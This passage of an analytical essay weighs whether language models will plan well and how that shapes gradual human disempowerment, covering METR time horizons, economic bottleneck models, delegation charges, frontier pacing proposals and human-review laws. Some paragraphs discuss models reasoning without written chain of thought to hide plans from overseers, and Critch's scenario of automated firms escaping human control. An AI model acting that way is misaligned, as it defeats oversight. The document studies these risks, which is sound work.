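The best-known measure comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

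Finishing a 16-hour programming job requires ordering its steps, so these models can plan tasks to some degree. But a 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time, and the same model's horizon at 80 per cent success was about 4 hours. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

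The larger doubt is whether models will become good at tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Developers train models by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. A computer can't check whether someone chose the right research project to start, and finding out may take years. In November METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.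 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and METR's own staff judged the designs. But designing a useful test requires deciding what is worth finding out, and planning towards an unclear goal requires something similar.

Records from inside AI companies show a similar pattern. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning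 made up very little of the text the agents produced.

The last two figures are imperfect measures of planning. A researcher may intervene because the agent has gone wrong or because she has changed her mind. The share of text understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and its code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out the uncertain cases.

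Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such records that the benchmarks are misleading. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on in-house tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI, or nearly nine hours, and 41 times longer for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the rest comes from the messiness of real work, and that the gap is growing.

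Systems that need this much direction can still have large effects. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for some 80 per cent of the speed-up. Staff said that research advanced mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

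There is less evidence about planning against people. One relevant ability is reasoning without writing it down, because overseers can check written reasoning for a hidden plan. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's leading model without its written "chain of thought". It roughly estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that Astra then completes half the time. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. It also measures only what a model can work out unseen, so it doesn't show whether the model has any aim to hide.

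The assumption that language models will never plan well goes against the trend. Their judgement has lagged behind their coding, but it could soon catch up. The assumption is still useful because it separates the claims that depend on models planning well from those that would hold even if they didn't.

### Stories that need able planners

The Production Web, Critch's story of automated companies that outgrow human control, could not begin if language models never planned well. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* opens the story with a new algorithm that combines "natural language processing and planning capabilities" and lets management software direct a company's staff. Without the algorithm, managers would use the software to read cash flows and draft messages, but people would still make every important decision. The web could not operate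 without human input, so people could stop it by withdrawing it.

The fastest version needs even more planning. Its automated organisations work out companies' secrets, publish selected news to make those companies keener to deal with the organisations, and persuade nuclear powers to disarm. Much of that is planning against people. Critch's variants end the same way whoever does what, but somebody or something has to be able to plan.

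Kulveit and colleagues make the broader assumption that AI could compete with people across nearly all kinds of thinking. They contrast AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to decide which sums were worth doing. They argue that AI increasingly does the sums and also reasons about when and how to use them. If language models never planned well, machines would do ever more of the work on long projects, but people would still have to decide what work to do, as they do with calculators.

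The same paper says that people can lose influence without any "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", as long as people and institutions follow their local incentives. That is compatible with the broad assumption, since software could do any job on request without acting on its own initiative. But if AI cannot break a vague aim into sensible requests, people have to do so, and institutions will still need those people.

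If language models never plan well, that mostly affects the worst outcomes. Absolute disempowerment requires an economy that keeps running when nobody can stop it, but relative disempowerment requires only that most people gradually lose influence, which can happen while a minority of people still makes the plans.

### What scarce planners would earn

Economists have a standard way to work out what happens when one input becomes abundant and another stays scarce. Let A be the amount of work AI does and H the amount of human planning, and let output be

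Y = (aA^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

Here a is the weight of AI in production and s is the elasticity of substitution between AI work and human planning. Suppose that planners earn what the last hour of planning adds to output, as they would in a competitive market. That hourly wage is (1 − a)H^(r−1) × Y^(1−r). Multiplying it by H and dividing by Y gives their share of income:

human income share = (1 − a)H^r / (aA^r + (1 − a)H^r)

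With a = 0.5 and H = 1, the human share is 50 per cent when AI work is 1. If AI work grows to 10, the human term stays at 0.5 and the AI term depends on s. If s is 0.5, r is −1 and the AI term is 0.5 × 1/10, or 0.05, so the human share rises to 0.5/0.55, or about 91 per cent. If s is 2, r is 0.5 and the AI term is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, so the human share falls to about 24 per cent.

| AI work | Output (s = 0.5) | Human share | Human income | Output (s = 2) | Human share | Human income |
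|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 1.7 | 4.3 | 24% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99% | 2.0 | 30.3 | 9% | 2.8 |

The bottleneck objection to gradual disempowerment is that progress in AI makes human planners more valuable as long as AI is a poor substitute for them. In the same way, a bakery's only oven becomes more valuable when the bakery has ten times as much flour. The planners' wages would rise, and their bargaining power with them.

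The bottleneck protects people's influence better than their living standards. With AI at 100, the planners earn 2.8 if AI is a good substitute and 2.0 if it is a poor one, even though their share of income is smaller in the first case. Someone who cared only about pay would choose the first economy, where people receive 9 per cent of income and have much less effect on what firms make.

So the objection depends on whether s is below 1, which probably varies by field. A firm that cannot plan an advertising campaign can replace the plan with many short tasks, by having software write a thousand advertisements, showing each to a few people and keeping the one that sells. Nobody can choose a bridge design or a military campaign by trying a thousand of them. Substitution should be easy where attempts cost little and results arrive quickly, and hard where a single mistake does serious damage and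 takes a long time to show. Firms also have a reason to reorganise their work so that it needs less planning, which would raise s over time.

The weight a could also rise as software takes over parts of planning. If it rose to 0.9 with s at 0.5, planners would receive about 53 per cent of income with AI at 10, instead of 91 per cent. With AI at 100, their share would rise back to 92 per cent. The Korinek and Suh model has the same race between automation and the build-up of machines, and people keep their position only while there is some work that machines still cannot do.

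### Weak links

Economists call a step that limits everything around it a weak link. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's quality is the quality of each step multiplied together, so one bad step spoils the rest.

Suppose a project has ten steps that must all go right. Software does nine of them, getting each right 99 per cent of the time, and a person does the tenth, planning, and gets it right 60 per cent of the time. The project succeeds about 55 per cent of the time. If the software made a tenth as many errors, success would rise only to 59 per cent. If instead a better planner got her step right 70 per cent of the time, it would rise to 64 per cent. The company should therefore pay well for the better planner, and she becomes worth more to it as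 the software improves.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI and argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Farming, for example, became much more productive during the twentieth century, and its share of American income fell to around 1 per cent because people spent what they saved on things that machines could not make so cheaply. In the formula with s and a both at 0.5, unlimited AI work could at most double output.

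OpenAI similarly expects that the least automatable tasks in its own laboratories will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit further progress. But it also plans to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so it expects some of these tasks to become automatable.

The weak-link models explain why planners would be valuable, but valuable workers have leverage only while nobody else can do their work. Air traffic controllers are a clear example of a bottleneck, since airlines can't fly normal schedules without them. When about 13,000 American controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The airlines lost money, but supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept a reduced service running until new recruits arrived.

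### A few planners may be enough

The formula doesn't show how many people do the planning. Suppose a firm employs four bookkeepers, each working 40 hours a week. Each spends 30 hours on invoices, which software can do, and 10 on matters that need planning, such as keeping the firm solvent when a large customer pays late. Once the software handles the invoices, 40 hours of work remain each week. One bookkeeper can do all of it, and her work is worth more than before, but the other three lose their jobs even though the software cannot plan.

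In an economy of a hundred workers, five planners might receive the 91 per cent, or about 18 per cent each. The other 95 would have to sell work that AI can also do. That work is part of A in the formula, so their wages come out of the remaining 9 per cent, along with the AI owners' income. The bottleneck therefore preserves humans' total influence while most people lose theirs.

Cheap work can also create more need for plans. If cheaper bookkeeping let four times as many small businesses open, there could be enough firms for four times as many bookkeepers to look after. The number of planners would depend on how many new projects became worth starting and whether each needed its own planner. But a plan is easier to copy than a day's labour. A chain whose forty shop managers each planned the stock for one shop could instead have one person write a plan for all forty and let software adjust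 the quantities.

Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe another way power becomes concentrated. Companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and skilled staff, so they build better products and gain more market share. These companies could also hire the scarce planners. Whittlestone and Clarke add that office workers displaced by language models may crowd into jobs that need social skill or dexterity, which are hard to automate but already badly paid. Their chapter predates ChatGPT, and they present these effects as plausible but did not measure them.

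Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the concentration of power in a small group of people from their own concern, which is that power passes to AI systems. If AI never plans well, their argument partly becomes a worry about concentration. Most citizens might notice little difference, since they would have no say in either case. But the members of a small ruling group die, quarrel, change their minds and can feel shame, so later generations might regain the lost power. This makes permanent disempowerment much harder to establish than it would be if AI systems held power.

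Even the supply of human planners could shrink. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills because they expect machines to take over. This happens whether or not the expectation proves correct. A student who reads in 2026 that AI will soon manage projects may train for something else, and a firm may stop giving beginners small projects to run. If the machines then fail to learn planning, fewer people will be able to do it. Those people will earn more, and the companies that employ them will be harder to challenge.

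### Direction without a planner

Software can also complete long tasks without a machine that plans them. An insurer can write down the twelve steps for handling a claim and have ordinary workflow software give each step to a language model. But errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. If an automatic check catches every error and the model tries the step once more, both attempts at a step fail only once in ten thousand times, and the hundred steps succeed 99 per cent of the time.

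This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the check is reliable, so it applies much better to processing claims, orders and tax returns than to strategy. But such procedures make up a large part of the work of companies and governments. People planned them, perhaps decades ago, so replacing the staff who follow them takes no new planning. Those staff now have some influence because they can bend the procedures.

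If language models never plan well, managers can do the planning. A manager who sets a target for quarterly profit gives a purpose to thousands of programs that finish short tasks. She remains answerable for her plans, but competition limits which ones she can choose. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes AI Impacts, a research group, on a man who uses AI for his own gain at the expense of everyone's future, summed up as "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". The group's example supposes an AI with bad values, but a system with no values could help Bob build the same business, and then no one in particular would control the future.

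Competition can push companies in one direction even when no one intends it. Suppose some companies lose their complaints lines to a software fault and happen to save money as a result. They would slowly outgrow the others, as the delegating firms did in the market-share model, although nobody had planned a world without complaints lines. Selection this slow would give people plenty of time to object, so it becomes a serious force only when managers copy what works, which they do. Critch's control loop, the pressure to produce more cheaply, works even if the companies have no foresight.

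Armed forces have less room for correction than markets do. Whittlestone and Clarke compare the flash crash of 2010 with automated military decisions that could escalate a conflict faster than anyone could intervene. An exchange can halt trading, but no authority could impose a halt on two hostile armies. Systems that each do one short task and react to each other within seconds would be enough to cause such an escalation. The comparison is based on strategic analysis, not an actual war, and governments can still choose to keep people in charge of such decisions.

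### Advice from systems that cannot plan

Weak planning would also weaken Shulman's remedy. An assistant that plans poorly could still skip stories about feuding neighbours for a reader, because the task is short and she can see the result. It would be far less useful to a citizens' group trying to change how a country taxes AI companies, which takes years of drafting, building alliances and responding to opponents. The companies could hire the scarce human planners, but the group probably could not.

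Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A model that is good at short tasks could draft a clear, well-organised housing bill in a few minutes, but the quality of the drafting wouldn't show whether landlords would find a way round it in three years. METR's staff could recognise useless test designs because they design tests for a living, whereas most legislators and voters have no such experience of the laws they have to judge.

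Bad advice is easier to notice if it fails soon. If an adviser gave obviously bad advice, people would stop using it, go back to their own judgement and keep their skills. The harmful case is an adviser that gives good short-term advice but bad long-term advice, because people would have good reason to trust it before it misled them.

Persuasion may not need planning. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people mainly by the number of claims it made. Language models could therefore remain excellent at persuading people but poor at working out where a policy leads. Citizens would meet AI persuasion every day in campaigns and advertisements, but would get little help from AI in foreseeing a policy's effects when they tried to organise a response. This would matter less if the persuasion mostly wore off, as it did in those experiments.

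The owner of the garden furniture shops would face the same shortage. Her agent can list the price of every timber supplier in Europe within a minute. But leaving the supplier she dislikes means finding replacements, renegotiating freight, raising some prices before others and keeping the bank patient for two years. If the agent cannot plan that, she needs someone like the head of purchasing she never replaced.

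## What would reduce the risk

Most technical work on AI safety aims to make individual systems behave well. Kulveit and colleagues think this cannot prevent gradual disempowerment by itself, because institutions can drift away from what people want while every system in them does its job correctly. Even if the garden furniture company's purchasing agent never lied and followed every instruction, the owner would still have nobody who knew the other timber suppliers.

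### What well-behaved systems contribute

Better alignment helps the people who give AI systems instructions, but it also makes delegation more attractive. If AI systems were so faithful that managers kept full control of a firm after handing it over, the managers of both firms in the game between reviewing and delegating would get 11 by delegating, a profit of 7 plus the full 4 for control, compared with 10 by reviewing. They would have nothing to regret and no reason to want a rule. Customers who could no longer find an employee to overrule a wrong decision would be as badly off as before. Better alignment is still worth having because every plan to use AI on people's behalf depends on it.

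Researchers look for deception by testing how AI systems behave when they don't seem to detect that they are being watched, and by reading the reasoning that models write out. These methods are the main defence against an AI that plans strategically against people. They would have made no difference to the sell program of 2010, which involved no deception, but they would help people who have to rely on a system's reports about itself. For example, the insurer's board could ask whether its new flood policy had taken effect and have good reason to believe the answer.

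A cap on planning ability would do more, since governments and firms would still need officials and managers. But AI could still compete for routine work, and a reviewer with 800 claims would have no more time to check them. The cap would be hard to write because METR's tests can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and a manager can always supply the plan herself. A country that ignored the cap would gain on those that kept it, so it would need the same kind of agreement as any other restraint on competition.

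Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence across society, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. They also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and machines responsive to people, though they have no method for it yet. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost to a limit, the more firms gain by getting round it.

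### A charge on delegation

In the two-firm game, managers gain 3 by delegating if the other firm reviews and 2 if it also delegates. A charge above 3 on full delegation therefore makes reviewing the better choice whatever the other firm does. The table shows the payoffs with a charge of 4.

| | Firm B reviews | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A reviews** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 9 |
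| **Firm A delegates** | A gets 9, B gets 6 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both firms review and get 10 instead of 8, and neither pays the charge. With a charge of 2.5, one firm would delegate and the other would review. A firm would still gain 0.5 by delegating while its rival reviewed, but would lose 0.5 by delegating if its rival had already done so.

The charge has to be much larger to deter managers who care only about profit. It must exceed 6, which is what they gain by delegating if the other firm reviews. They are also the managers who would lobby against it.

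Suppose that firm B is in a country without the charge. Its managers get 13 by delegating while firm A reviews. Firm A's managers would get only 4 by delegating too, so they keep reviewing and get 6. Firm B keeps the whole gain, including most of firm A's customers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence.

A country could reduce this problem by charging for delegation to AI on everything sold within its borders, wherever the seller is. The European Union has applied a similar charge since January 2026 to the carbon that foreign producers emit in making steel, cement and a few other goods. A charge on delegation would be harder to apply, because officials can estimate a steelworks' emissions but can't tell from a garden table whether a person or a program chose the timber. It also wouldn't protect the country's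 exporters in foreign markets.

To enforce a charge on AI decisions made without human review, even within one country, an inspector would have to distinguish a firm that reviews its decisions from one that pays somebody to click "approve". Nobody has tried such a charge. A law requiring review has the same effect if the fine, multiplied by the chance that an inspector finds the breach, exceeds what the firm gains by delegating.

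### Slowing the companies that build the models

Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a government could supervise them more easily than every firm that uses software. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for these companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wanted them to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he wanted governments and industry to manage the pace together. He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

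Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law Amodei outlined in his second essay, at the end of November. Developers would assess risks when they began training a new model, when they began using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, to allow time for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei would rather block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities than cap computing power, but he proposes no thresholds. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones.

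Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He presents Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and thinks self-regulation is not enough because one careless company could endanger everybody. OpenAI replied within hours. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI also suggested a way to track progress by publishing its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text.

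None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to the industry's role in setting the pace. Karpf agrees that the commercial race is dangerous and that regulation can change what companies find profitable, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

The most detailed plan is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Each company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Work on capabilities could use no more than 15 per cent of the company's computing, compared with 64 per cent at the company in their example. Larsen and Dean admit that many jobs are hard to classify. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by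 about a year, and they think that would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover.

The plan would slow improvements in AI but leave companies with more of it to sell, because they would move computing from research to other uses. In one illustration of a slower pace, the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. This is a problem for gradual disempowerment because the systems already on sale are good enough to sort claims and rank news. Slowing the developers therefore helps most with the mechanisms that depend on AI being good at planning. It also gives schools, courts and wages time to adjust, as in Korinek and Suh's race between automation and the building of machines, but it would not have helped the insurer's reviewer.

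Extra time would help only if people used it. Mowshowitz writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He notes that many people now say they don't want to hand the future over to AI, but he thinks the pressures toward doing so are strong.

### What happens if one country slows down alone

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead, although limits on computing would shrink that lead. This answers the usual objection that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. According to the article, Chinese laboratories are about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following saves them effort because they can train on the outputs of American models and reuse methods that others have already tested.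 If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would also have less to learn from.

This is one analyst's estimate, and it could be wrong if Chinese laboratories depend less on American ones. If it is right, the country outside the rule gains less from the race to build models than firm B gains in the game. That limit doesn't apply to delegation itself, because a foreign furniture chain can let software run its purchasing without the American chain doing so first.

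In June, Anthropic suggested a wider agreement, a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company offered few specifics but named agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Under the main one, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Nobody can count the uses of a program the way inspectors counted missiles, but Larsen and Dean's audited logs would make it possible to count at least the computing.

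### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an independent evaluator, and makes a board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed.

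Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". In the two-firm game, a promise like this can last if each side can see whether the other is keeping it. Outside evaluators could make that possible, but the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the evaluators report to each company's own board. A company's rivals could therefore be unable to tell for years whether it was keeping its promise. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which could solve part of this problem.

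The accord is also about hacking, weapons and models that escape control, and doesn't deal with how many decisions companies and ministries hand over to AI. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, about 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October. That report would be the federal government's next occasion to take up the question.

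### Trading halts as a working precedent

Stock exchanges already have a rule that makes competing firms stop trading at the same moment. After share prices fell by more than a fifth on one day in October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. Today a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13 per cent fall stops it again, and a 20 per cent fall ends the trading day. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

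After the 2010 crash, regulators added price limits for individual shares. If a share's price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. A sell program like the one in 2010 could still follow its owner's instructions exactly, but it could no longer push a share down to a penny.

Rules that halt trading after a sharp fall in prices work because an exchange sees every trade and can stop all of them, so no firm loses business to a rival by stopping. Everybody accepts the number that triggers a halt, and a pause of a few minutes does little harm. A badly chosen trigger can still make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced halts at falls of 5 and 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and on 7 January trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days.

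The idea could also work in other markets where programs react to each other within seconds, including online advertising and electricity trading. A platform that sees every transaction could apply it without any foreign government's consent. Slow changes, such as the newspaper's drift toward quarrels, have no such trigger.

### Laws that require a person to decide

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but in most of those cases people can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

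The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so one click by an employee might take a decision outside the rule. Courts have narrowed this gap. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily. The same year, an appeals court in Amsterdam found that Uber employees who reviewed the software's decisions to bar drivers had little more than a symbolic role. But these cases reached court because individuals, with help, found out what had happened and sued.

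Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applicants or assesses credit, to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign this oversight to trained people with the authority to carry it out. These duties were to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for some systems, mainly those built into regulated products. Article 14 does not require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors.

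California has gone further for dismissals. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The act bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system's output. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the output using the information behind it or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The employer can't use any output that the reviewer is unable to corroborate.

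National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports a worker as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the worker's file and finds that she was on protected leave has to discard the report. Requiring reviewers to give evidence for their decisions is stricter than requiring their approval, because they can approve a report without checking anything.

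The law is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. It leaves out hiring, so the garden furniture company could go on using software to reject most of its nine hundred applicants. It also leaves out contractors, and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* notes that legislators removed protections for gig workers. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors. A union can waive the rules in a collective agreement.

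The penalty is $500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal properly takes two hours of a manager's time and costs $100, the penalty alone outweighs the saving from skipping the check only if the state discovers more than one in five skipped checks. Other remedies in the law might make skipping more expensive, but much will depend on how often officials investigate.

### Does compulsory review change outcomes?

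A court can correct an automated system when the staff who can override it rarely do. In 2014, Polish employment offices began using a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The scoring ended in 2019, after the country's human rights commissioner challenged it before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it.

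In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 of these policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require, and that the requirement can make faulty software look acceptable. He would instead require agencies, before introducing an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

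*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, though the combination did help where people alone outperformed the AI. This suggests that adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. The experiments measured performance, not influence, so review may still be useful for keeping a person accountable for the decision.

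A law could set a standard for the share of errors that human reviewers catch. Airport software already inserts images of weapons into the scans of real bags, and supervisors record how many each screener reports. An insurer could likewise plant wrong payments among its 800 daily claims, and a regulator could require the insurer's reviewers to catch a given share of them. The insurer could meet the standard with twenty reviewers or with one who reads only the doubtful claims. The rule could still fail if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, and it would cost money that competitors abroad didn't have to spend.

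### Taxes and wage insurance

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates, partly to redistribute it and partly to subsidise human participation in important fields. Income support pays people whether or not any institution needs them, so it moves the burden of protecting their interests from the economy to the state. A subsidy for employing people keeps them inside institutions, where they can still object. But it can also create jobs that consist only of approving what the software proposes, which moves that burden back to oversight.

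In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a set of economic policies that includes capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes another at lower pay. The United States has offered it to some older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the scheme paid for itself. Wage insurance helps people stay in work only if there are other jobs they can take.

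Taxes on AI income need cooperation between governments because companies can move profits. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed in principle on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. In January 2026, after pressure from the United States, they agreed to exempt groups with an American parent, including many of the largest AI companies, from its main rules. A government can still tax these companies' sales to its citizens, as several European countries do with digital services, but it risks retaliation.

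### A share of the machines

A state could give its citizens ownership of capital instead of taxing the people who own it. At a return of 4 per cent, each person would need capital of 500,000 to replace an income of 20,000 a year. For the five million people in the income-support example, that is 2.5 trillion. Norway's fund holds over $300,000 per person, which would provide about $9,000 a year under the country's guideline of spending 3 per cent of the fund each year.

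Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. A dividend from a public fund therefore depends on politicians, much as income support does. A state that owned a large part of the AI industry would also profit from the companies it was supposed to restrain.

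Personal accounts avoid both problems, since a minister can't easily take back shares that people already own. Under a 2025 law, the American government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. At a 5 per cent annual return, this would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday and then yield less than $100 a year. The deposits would have to be hundreds of times larger to replace a wage.

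People can also sell what they own. In 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little or put them into funds that failed, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would make the shares more like a pension. And shareholders in companies run by software would still face the problem Millidge described, that they know far less than whoever runs the firm.

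Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and their participation in markets. The simplest way is to refuse them legal personhood, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Every asset then belongs to a person or an organisation that somebody can sue. The rule causes little disruption today because hardly anyone wants software to own anything. Its weakness is that companies are legal persons too. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that, under American company law, someone could set up a company, bind it by charter to follow a program, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. A legislature could require every company to have a human director, but a director who signs whatever the program proposes would provide only nominal oversight.

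### Noticing in time

People need to notice that they are losing influence before they can correct it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking economic measures such as AI's share of output, along with how much of what people read and watch comes from AI and how common close relationships with AI systems become. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex new laws are, how much AI contributes to drafting and enforcing them, and how well voting still changes what governments do. They also want to track how the economy, culture and politics influence one another, for example by measuring how much lobbying AI does.

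Official figures of this kind are starting to appear. From 1 January 2027, another new Californian law, SB 951, will require employers that announce mass layoffs caused by automation to say in the notice how many people will lose their jobs, in which occupations, and what kind of technology will do the work. The state will publish summaries of these notices.

Employers may not admit that automation caused a layoff. New York added a box for automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and for at least the first few months no employer ticked it. California's law also does not cover jobs that disappear without a dismissal. The garden furniture company would not have filed a notice when its head of purchasing retired and the owner left the post empty.

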